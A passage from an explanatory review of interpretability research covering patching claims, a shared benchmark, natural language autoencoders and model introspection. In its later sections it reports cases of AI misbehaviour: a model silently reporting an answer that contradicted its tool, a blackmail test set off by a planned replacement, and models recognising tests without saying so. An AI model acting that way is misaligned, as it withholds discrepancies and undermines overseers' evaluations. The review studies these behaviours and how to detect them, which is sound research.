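An accurate probe shows only that information can be decoded from a model's activations. Patching and steering test whether changing those activations changes the output, but researchers often describe the results as having found "the" mechanism. Patching in a component may be sufficient to change the output even though the model could perform the task without it, as the Name Movers and their backups show. Likewise, a vector may make a model more honest even if the model does not use that vector to represent honesty.

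Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supports. They inferred the strength of each claim mainly from its verbs, such as "encodes" and "mediates". Some researchers may have used these words loosely, so the survey is better evidence that the language is ambiguous than that the findings are wrong.

They also say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for simple cases, since we can rerun a model on the same prompt with one activation changed and see whether it refuses. Deciding what should stay fixed is harder, as they also note. If we ablate the Name Movers and let later heads respond, the logit difference falls by 5%, but if we prevent other heads from responding, as path patching does, changing even one Name Mover causes a large drop.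 Both results are correct, so we can't answer "Would the model have answered differently without these heads?" until we specify whether the backup heads may compensate.

Some researchers would rather avoid these questions and judge a method by whether it helps with a practical task. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a practice task matters only if it carries over to the real one, and that knowing why a method works helps predict when it will fail. Their argument is strong for deception monitors, because developers can't easily find out in advance how a deployed model might deceive them. It is weaker for tools whose failures developers notice and can easily correct.

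### A common benchmark

Differences in prompts, ablations and scores make it hard to tell whether a new method is better than an old one. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods under the same conditions. It uses four tasks: indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-2 small answers 92% of the indirect object prompts correctly but fewer than 10% of the questions in each of the other tasks, which is one reason the field should not rely on it alone.

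The benchmark fixes the altered prompt that supplies the patched activations for each original prompt, so entrants can't choose a convenient one. It also keeps a private test set, whose indirect-object examples contain names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

One part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits. Its faithfulness score has the same form as the normalised patching effect:

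f = (circuit − empty circuit) / (whole model − empty circuit),

where each term is a logit difference and the empty circuit is the model with every component ablated. Each method has to produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. This prevents a method from winning through a lucky choice of size.

Mueller and colleagues then calculate two summaries. The first is the area under f across all sizes, which is larger for circuits that do the task well. The second is the area between f and 1, which is larger the further a circuit's performance is from the model's in either direction. If f were 0.8 at every size, the two areas would be 0.8 and 0.2. If f were 1.2 at every size, they would be 1.2 and 0.2. Someone who wants to explain a model's mistakes should care more about the second, because a circuit that leaves out the Negative Name Movers may do the task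 better than the model but be a worse explanation of it.

The best methods for finding circuits were attribution methods, which use gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once, and methods that learn which components they can switch off. The other part of the benchmark tests how well methods find where a model stores a particular variable, such as the digit carried in a sum. DAS did best, while features from sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

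The sparse autoencoder result agrees with the comparisons for probes. When researchers already know what they are looking for, a method trained to find it does better. The success of DAS is harder to interpret because DAS trains a direction to have the right effect when patched, and the benchmark scores directions by their effects when patched. The private test set would expose a direction that worked only for familiar names, but not necessarily one that worked through a dormant route, which could be just as effective with new names. To rule this out, an entrant would also have to show that the direction varies on ordinary prompts in a way that later layers respond to, and that patching the whole component has a similar effect.

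## Translating activations into text and reconstructing them

Probing and patching require a researcher to choose a property first. An auditor investigating a model's strange behavior may not know which property to choose, and would rather have a tool that describes an activation in plain English. In May 2026, Anthropic published such a tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). The main stage of its training needs no labels, because a description counts as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it, even if the description is false.

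### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build an NLA from two copies of the model they want to study. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation h inserted where the numbers for an ordinary word would go. It writes four or five short snippets of text, z. The second copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z without seeing h, and a final learned step converts its own last activation into an estimate of h, written R(z). Training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

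L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

For most of the work on Claude models, h came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.

As a plain copy, the verbaliser wrote nonsense because it had never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore gave both copies a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at each cut. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about the activations, and the researchers admit that their prompt "leads the witness".

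In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbaliser writes descriptions and the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each one. Training makes the descriptions that led to small reconstruction errors more likely, and the same step adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors. A penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting far from the style it learned in the warm start. Nobody checks at any stage whether the descriptions are true.

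### How much of the activation survives

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the reconstruction error with the error of always guessing the average activation, h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each activation's squared distance from the average is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If the reconstructor produces (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), each squared error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, so the FVE is 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36. If better descriptions change the reconstructions to (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), each squared error falls to 0.125 and the FVE rises to 0.75.

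The real figures were similar. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3–0.4, and the finished NLAs for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6–0.8. Even an FVE of 0.8 leaves a fifth of the variation unexplained, and the score doesn't show what is missing. Activations may differ mostly in topic and grammar, with the model's suspicion that it is being tested accounting for very little of the variation. A description that left out the suspicion could still score well.

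### How false text can get a good score

The verbaliser and the reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which, say, the number of commas carries information. The training loss L does not prevent this. In some early runs without the warm start, the text degenerated into gibberish while the fraction of variance explained (FVE) went up.

The text can also contain details that don't affect the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a description saying that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may use only those two words. If so, deleting the part about bad news would leave the score unchanged. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class,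 would lower the score only if the new words moved the reconstruction away from h.

A false detail might even help the reconstruction. In *Cycle consistent activation oracles*, Chalnev, who independently developed a very similar method, gives an example in which the input was about Alice giving apples to Bob, but the text produced from one activation was about Sarah giving away marbles. A reconstructor would probably get closer to the original activation from the marbles text than from "somebody does something", so training may favour a specific wrong guess over a cautious true statement.

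### Tests for a private code

If the two models relied on exact wording, rewording the text should make the reconstruction much worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their snippets and translated them into French. The FVE dropped only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow during training. The FVE fell much more when they removed contradictory claims or cut the text to two or three sentences, but those changes also delete information.

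Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested one of the NLAs released for open models. Having another model paraphrase a description did only 2.1% as much damage as replacing it with the description of a different activation.

These tests are good evidence against a code based on punctuation or exact phrasing, but they can't detect words that have changed their meaning. Suppose the verbaliser always wrote "formal tone" when the model was hesitating. A French translation would still contain the equivalent phrase, so the reconstructor would still recover the hesitation, and a human reader would be misled in both languages. Researchers could expose this only by testing cases where they know what the activation should contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five such tests, including inferring a user's gender or occupation, and the descriptions became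 more informative as training went on. Some gains were small, such as Opus 4.6's rise from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the input, and these are the easiest confabulations to catch because anyone with the transcript can check them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the input from the descriptions and compare them with the text. They found false claims "at a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The researchers recommend reading descriptions for their themes rather than relying on individual claims.

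In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained other NLAs on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. As training continued, the NLAs' descriptions became more useful for predicting what the models would do, but they also contained more unsupported details. These details increased more slowly when the training signal was based on distinguishing distributions of activations instead of reconstructing a single activation.

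Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially when they did this only for the last 50 training steps, but doing it throughout training made the text vague and full of hedges, which is an easy way to avoid saying anything false. This training can use only claims that someone can check against the input, so it may not make claims about the model's reasoning more accurate.

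Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims were more likely to be true if they also appeared at earlier tokens. But these repetitions aren't independent, because neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and the same verbaliser describes them all.

They also deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the input hurt it more than deleting an unrelated one, though both trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld take this to suggest that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and that true claims help more only because they are usually the closest.

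Denamganaï's main experiment tests this more directly. In all 320 comparisons, the reconstructor's output was closer to an activation when it was given that activation's own description than when it was given another activation's. He then changed a single claim in the correct description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright". The original description produced the closer reconstruction only 60.2% of the time, which could be chance, given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. But the experiment assumes that the NLA's original description is true, and many such descriptions contain false claims. If the original claim was already false, there is no reason to expect it to produce a closer reconstruction, so the experiment may underestimate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones.

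Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the descriptions with the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features active at the same point and found strong agreement. This supports the themes of the descriptions, but SAE features tend to be too broad to confirm specific claims. A feature for Korean history would be equally consistent with a true claim about the passage and the false one about the chronicle.

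### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

Researchers can also use an edited description to steer the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written anything, the NLA text mentioned a rabbit. The model then ended the couplet with "rabbit".

The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text, "habit" to "house", and "carrots" to "cheese". They put both versions through the reconstructor and subtracted one result from the other:

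Δ = R(z_edited) − R(z_original)

They then steered with this direction at the end of the first line, at strength α:

h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

When α was large enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Haiku 3.5, where earlier research had located the layer involved in planning rhymes, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse".

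The experiment shows that the reconstructor turns "mouse" into activations that affect the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the original text was true, because a strong enough push towards "mouse" might change the rhyme even in a model that had planned nothing. The case that the model had planned "rabbit" also depends on the earlier research, which found planning in Haiku 3.5 by other methods.

A second experiment addresses the concern that the edit simply makes a particular word more likely. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt (the developer's instructions) stating that even numbers earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited the NLA text to state that even numbers are penalised, and steered the model with the resulting difference at a single token. Odd answers became more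 common than with a random vector, although the edit changed only words about reward.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the text captured the model's belief about its situation, but Šekrst and Geld point out that the vector may act like a changed prompt. The steering would look the same if the altered state were a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain answer. Small changes to the prompt also alter how often the model answers with an even number, and the researchers say that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

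### Why Claude answered in Russian

The best-supported NLA finding comes from an audit of Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one conversation where the model replied in Russian, the NLA text described the user as a native Russian speaker even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian.

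Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then counted references to languages in the NLA text for five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. The language it eventually used appeared consistently from early on, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. They suspected that some training examples had foreign prompts translated into English but answers left untranslated, which would have taught the model to guess a user's "real" language from slight cues. They searched the data and found such examples.

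This is the sort of outside evidence that Freud's critics asked for, because the faulty data existed regardless of how anyone read the NLA text, and the search for it could have failed. But the discovery mainly confirms the explanation of the behaviour, and doesn't settle whether the model "suspected" that the user was Russian or had merely learned to associate certain cues with Russian answers. An engineer who had seen only the odd replies might also have thought of mismatched translations, though the early references to Russian made that idea much easier to think of.

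In another case, Opus 4.6 worked on a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged its calculator tool to return 492, but the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the NLA text, it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91, active since the model read the question, contributed more to the answer than a feature for the tool's 92.

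The NLA text also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the mismatch and had not planned to deceive anyone. That is plausible, but the graph supports only the account of where 491 came from, not the claim that the model registered anything as deceptive.

### Does Claude suspect a test?

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether Claude will blackmail an engineer at a simulated company after learning that he plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning. But the NLA text included the sentence "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

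Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe whether the model believed it was being tested. They therefore treated this as a problem of construct validity and asked whether their measure rises and falls when the belief should. To score a conversation, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and produced an NLA description for each. A language model grader then checked whether each description referred to a test. If it flagged any of the 50, the conversation counted as "aware". Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

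That figure measures how the descriptions were read and doesn't show that they are right. Even as a measure of reading, it needs other evidence to support it. If the grader wrongly flagged 1% of descriptions at random, about 40% of ordinary conversations would count as aware (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The researchers' results on real conversations show that the grader did much better than this.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares 16 evaluations with real conversations, measuring how often the text translated from activations suggested that the model thought it was being tested. This measure flagged 2 of 50 conversations (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and both were about designing evaluations. The paper treats 4% as an approximate false positive rate, although with only 50 conversations the true rate could be under 1% or as high as 14%. The flagged share exceeded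 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in words. The share was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and less than 1% in ordinary use of Claude's website.

**Steering.** The researchers took the difference in activations between a prompt stating that the model is being tested and a matched control prompt. On all six evaluations they tried, adding this vector raised the measure and subtracting it lowered it. This is the weakest of the three results because they added the vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The verbaliser may simply have described the added vector, whether or not the vector changed what the model believed.

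Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to sound like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure was equal or lower on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

All three results went in the predicted direction, but other explanations also fit them. Šekrst and Geld note that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would also respond to these manipulations. The grader's criteria make this explanation more likely, because it counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions). A student can recognise an exam-style question in a textbook without thinking she is sitting an exam. Flagging the two conversations about designing evaluations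 was the same kind of mistake.

The suspicion might also come from the verbaliser, which is a copy of Claude. If it can work out from the activation that the input involves an engineer, an affair and a shutdown, it might conclude on its own that the story is a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than with a model that reads the whole transcript, because the verbaliser sees only one activation, but they call that argument speculation.

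On the blackmail test, the only evaluation where the model often said outright that it suspected a test, the NLA measure was lower than the rate of such statements. Sampling 50 tokens from thousands explains part of this, since most would miss the relevant passage. But even at tokens right next to the model's statement, the NLA text didn't mention a test. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a model suspects nothing, and the researchers advise using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

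A better experiment would separate format from belief. Researchers could leave a benchmark question unchanged and add convincing evidence that the question comes from a student doing homework. The measure should fall if it tracks belief and stay the same if it tracks the question's format.

### Does the text reveal more than the input?

Much of what an NLA writes could come from the input alone. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this problem text inversion. The tool recovers the words near the activation and paraphrases them, so its output appears to describe the model's internal state when it only restates the prompt.

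The name comes from work on a related tool, the activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" *Activation Oracles* reports that oracles can recover information that a model learned in training and that doesn't appear in the input. But *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that on those tasks their answers were often too vague to refute, and confidently wrong when the oracles were pressed for details. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) has since released tests designed to control for text inversion.

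A question can also suggest its own answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalisers into oracles, simply rewording the question shifted scores by about 10% in either direction. An NLA receives no such question, so its mention of Russian is better evidence than an oracle's "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?"

In 2025, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tested whether text inversion could explain the results of earlier translation methods. It used one model to reconstruct the input text from an activation, then answered the questions from that text alone. This did as well as direct translation on half of the tasks, and the input could partly explain the results on the rest.

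Bazzani and Mossing report the most encouraging result for NLAs. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer the age of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer, phrasing the request in 32 ways. With almost every phrasing, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. The descriptions seem to bring out knowledge that the model has but doesn't report when asked.

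The information was still in the document, though, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when given only the document. Training may also have taught the verbaliser to make inferences that Qwen doesn't make. To check, researchers could train another copy of Qwen on the same summaries, let it describe the document directly, and see whether its descriptions help as much as the verbaliser's.

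A harder test would use a secret that exists only in the model's weights. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing NLAs to twelve models trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in the NLA text at 14–27% of positions. This is good evidence that NLAs can reveal information that is not stated in the transcript, but someone who read enough of the hints might also guess the word.

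NLAs have done worse on questions about why a model acted as it did. Bazzani and Mossing cite research by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods, including NLAs, were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing themselves gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong answer, and used NLA text to judge whether the mark had caused the error. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps. On two other tests, including one about the hidden steps in solving mathematics problems, performance declined with further training while the reconstructions kept improving. An auditor therefore can't assume that the NLA with the highest FVE is the most informative.

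### Who can check the results

Anthropic has released its training code, along with trained NLAs for several open models that anyone can try on the website Neuronpedia. Training an NLA takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. Outsiders may not need to train a new NLA for every model, because *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA loses little FVE when applied to a lightly retrained version of its original model.

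Chalnev's work shows that the basic method works outside Anthropic. On Qwen3-8B, the original activation was the closest of 1,000 candidates to its reconstruction 95.7% of the time. But ordinary probes did better than the text on all six classification tasks. At the last token, a probe identified a passage's language with 99.5% accuracy. The text did no better than guessing at first, and reached 78.5% after Chalnev added other languages to the training data. For sums with two-digit answers, a probe read the first digit from the activation perfectly, but the text never gave the full answer. When an NLA's text leaves something out, that is therefore only weak evidence that the activation doesn't contain it.

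Outside researchers have replicated the reconstructions and the confabulation, but not the findings about Claude. Bazzani worked in an Anthropic programme, and Mossing works at the company and co-wrote the original paper, so their study is only partly independent. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot obtain the activations of Opus 4.6, so they cannot rerun the language-switching analysis or the three manipulations on that model, though they could run the same manipulations on an open one.

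Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, offer a stricter test than any of the three. They trained an open model to print a particular symbol in its answer when it recognises an evaluation, so each prompt has a label. Activation oracles predicted the symbol with a median AUROC of 0.632 across four benchmarks, where guessing gives 0.5. The other methods they tried were not reliable either, and they did not test NLAs.

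They also report the closest thing to outside evidence about Opus 4.6, which comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. The rate at which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. This supports the general claim that Opus 4.6 can recognise many more tests than it mentions. But asking afterwards prompts the model to reconsider the whole conversation as a possible test, so the answers don't show what it had recognised while it was working.

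## Asking models about their own states

Anyone can ask a model what it suspects or wants, without access to its activations. The AI Security Institute, for example, asked Opus 4.6 whether an interaction had been a test. Models usually answer such questions fluently, but a model might give the same answer whatever state it was in. Language models learn from diaries, novels and interviews in which people describe their inner lives, and later training teaches them how an assistant should talk about itself. A model can write "that request made me uneasy" simply because a thoughtful narrator would have written it.

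People misreport themselves too. Nisbett and Wilson, who ran the experiment with the teacher's accent, also asked shoppers to choose the best of several identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour from general ideas about what causes such behaviour, and are right only when those ideas happen to fit. A language model could explain its behaviour in the same way, since it has absorbed far more of these ideas than any person has.

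### When a report counts as evidence

Grünbaum's ratio also applies to self-reports. A model trained to call itself calm in every conversation will do so whether or not it is calm. The ratio is then 1, and the report is not evidence that the model is calm, even when it is true.

A report can also be accurate without depending on the state it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to, without examining anything inside itself. The paper therefore requires that the state cause the report, so that a different state would have produced a different description.

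He adds that the state must influence the report inside the network, not through text the model has already written. A model that has mentioned the sea in every sentence could infer from its own text, as any reader could, that something is pushing it towards the sea. The model must also register something about its state before reporting it. Suppose researchers stimulate neurons that make a model likely to write "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then write "love" because that is now the most likely word. In that case, the state caused the report without the model recognising anything about it.

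Experiments can fail these requirements in ways that are easy to miss. In one kind of study, Llama 3.1 8B read short descriptions of actions, each with a label that researchers had computed from the model's own activations, and then predicted the labels of new descriptions. Its success is not good evidence that it can access its activations, because Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, trained simple probes on only the inputs to the first layer, and these predicted the labels at least as well. When they used labels that no longer matched the meaning of the descriptions, the model did little better than it would have by always guessing the more common label.

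### Planting a thought

To test whether a state causes a report, researchers need to know what the state is, and the surest way to know is to create it themselves. Lindsey did this with concept injection, which uses steering. He recorded a model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about bread", subtracted its average activation for other words, and added the resulting vector to the activations in a different conversation. In that conversation, he had told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into it, and he asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

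A trial counted as a success only if the model coherently reported an injection, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

These figures make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could still be about 3%, so a correct report is at least six times as likely with an injection as without one (20/3 ≈ 6.7). A failure to report is nearly as common with an injection (80%) as without one (a ratio of about 0.8). The 20% may be slightly too high, because Lindsey chose the layer and strength that worked best.

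Lindsey tested whether injection simply made the model say "yes" more often. He injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers "no", and it did not say "yes" more often. He also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought so that it could talk about the concept. When he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of injections.

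In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added that the ocean remained calm. The injected concept had plainly affected the output, but the model did not recognise it. Stronger injections often produced output that was fixated on the concept or was gibberish. Even successful trials support only the claims that the model detected an injection and named the concept. Opus 4.1 also described one injected concept as "overly intense", which the experiment cannot confirm.

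In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, then asked Claude about it. Claude called the word an accident. But when he also injected the "bread" vector into the activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier activations, as the causal criterion requires. The answer was also false, in the sense that Lindsey had chosen the word. A report can therefore depend on an internal state and still be wrong about where the behaviour came from, as the shoppers' reports were.

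### Detecting a change without knowing its content

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's main experiment on two large open models, using 821 concepts. The percentages cover only coherent answers, and the ranges show how much the rates varied with the injection layer.

| Model | Reported an injection | Named the concept | False alarms without injection |
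|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9% | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7% | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The models often reported that something had happened without being able to say what. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things. If the models had sensed part of the content, their mistakes should have resembled it, as "cake" resembles "bread". Lindsey found a similar pattern in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to refuse less. When it claimed to detect a thought that nobody had injected, it most often named "apple" and "elephant".

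Lederman and Mahowald infer that these models detect a disturbance by one mechanism and arrive at its content by another. The wrong guesses alone don't prove this. Their grader had instructions to be extremely lenient, so it may have counted some related guesses as correct, which would make the remaining errors look less related than they were. Three other experiments give the inference better support:

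- They replaced the model's "Ok" at the start of the conversation with the concept itself, such as "Bread". This raised Qwen's naming rate by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4.
- They stopped injecting at the end of the prompt instead of continuing through the answer. Qwen detected injections almost as often, but mentioned the right concept much less when the injection was in a middle or late layer.
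- They recorded when each guess appeared. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

The model may therefore name the concept correctly largely because the steering keeps pushing it towards "bread" until it writes the word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people may notice that something has affected them and then make up what it was.

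The detection rates may also be inflated, because steering can make a model say "yes" to unrelated questions. At one layer and strength where Qwen often detected injections, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The absence of false alarms in the table doesn't rule out this tendency, which appears only when researchers steer the model. Qwen still said "yes" more often to the question about its own state, so Lederman and Mahowald think there is a real effect at this layer. At many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

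### The mechanism in Gemma 3

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the parts of the open model Gemma 3 27B that produce these reports. Lindsey co-wrote the paper, so the study is not an independent check on his own, but others can repeat it.

Researchers found features that promote the answer "No" by default and called them gates. Injecting a concept activates many features in earlier layers, called "evidence carriers", which suppress the gates and let the model answer "Yes". Different concepts activate different carriers, but these act on a common set of gates. This would explain how a model could detect an injected concept without identifying it.

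Interventions support this account. When Macar and colleagues reset the gates to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of cases. Naming the concept depended mostly on other mechanisms in later layers.

How often the model said "yes" also depended on its training. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so a "yes" was not evidence of an injection. The finished model had no false alarms but detected only 10.8% of injections at a moderate strength. Macar and colleagues then removed a direction involved in refusing requests, and detection rose to 63.8%, with 7.3% false alarms. A "yes" from the altered model was still about nine times as likely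 with an injection as without. Many of the original denials apparently came from what training had taught the model to say about itself rather than from a lack of information.

Researchers disagree about which components matter. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a small circuit of attention heads that recurs in three families of models, while Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much in Gemma 3. *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025), which trained models to detect steering, also reports that disabling attention heads in Gemma 2 9B made almost no difference. The trained models detected steering much better than untrained ones, with up to 95.5% accuracy on new concepts according to Macar and colleagues. But training may have built a special detector, so this result doesn't show what the models could do before training.

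### Is noticing an anomaly introspection?

Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "something unusual is happening" were true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, they added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern but often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When Singh and colleagues offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama still made this mistake, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

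Lindsey has a partial answer for Claude. He injected a concept while the model processed an unrelated sentence, and it could often name the "thought" and also copy the sentence correctly, so it had not simply mistaken the injection for text. That experiment tested whether the model could distinguish the injected concept from the sentence, whereas Singh and colleagues tested whether it could identify which kind of interference had occurred.

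*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that detecting an anomaly is introspection, provided that the anomaly is internal and causes the report, and that the report does more than translate it into words. Singh and colleagues also require a separate state in the model that represents the first state as altered. They point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever certain numbers exceeded a threshold. Its reports might be very reliable, but few people would say it was monitoring its own thoughts.

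The evidence supports relying on some models' reports that something is unusual, within the range of conditions tested. It gives much less support to what they say about its cause or content.

### The words a model is ready to say

An injected vector is an artificial state, and a model may handle it differently from a state of its own. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the states that Claude could put into words if asked. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5.

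Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to an activation h would change the model's final activations at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 varied passages to obtain a matrix J for each layer. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the lens gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score:

scores = W · J · h

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its last activation into word scores. In a single passage, an activation might favour "soccer" only because of the sentence it appears in. Averaging over many passages picks out directions that tend to make the model output "soccer" across contexts. Gurnee and colleagues call combinations of up to about 25 such directions the J-space. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in activations.

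The researchers tested what the directions do by swapping the amounts of two directions in an activation. Suppose the direction for "spider" were (1, 0, 0), the direction for "ant" were (0, 1, 0), and the activation were (3, 0.5, 2). The swap gives (0.5, 3, 2), which replaces "spider" with "ant" as the stronger of the two and leaves the rest unchanged. When Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", though the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. After the swap, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, the swap produced the matching new answer 70% of the time.

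Gurnee and colleagues also took vectors for these middle steps that were found without the lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up only about 10–15% of the vector's variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they prevented the swap from changing the J-space later on.

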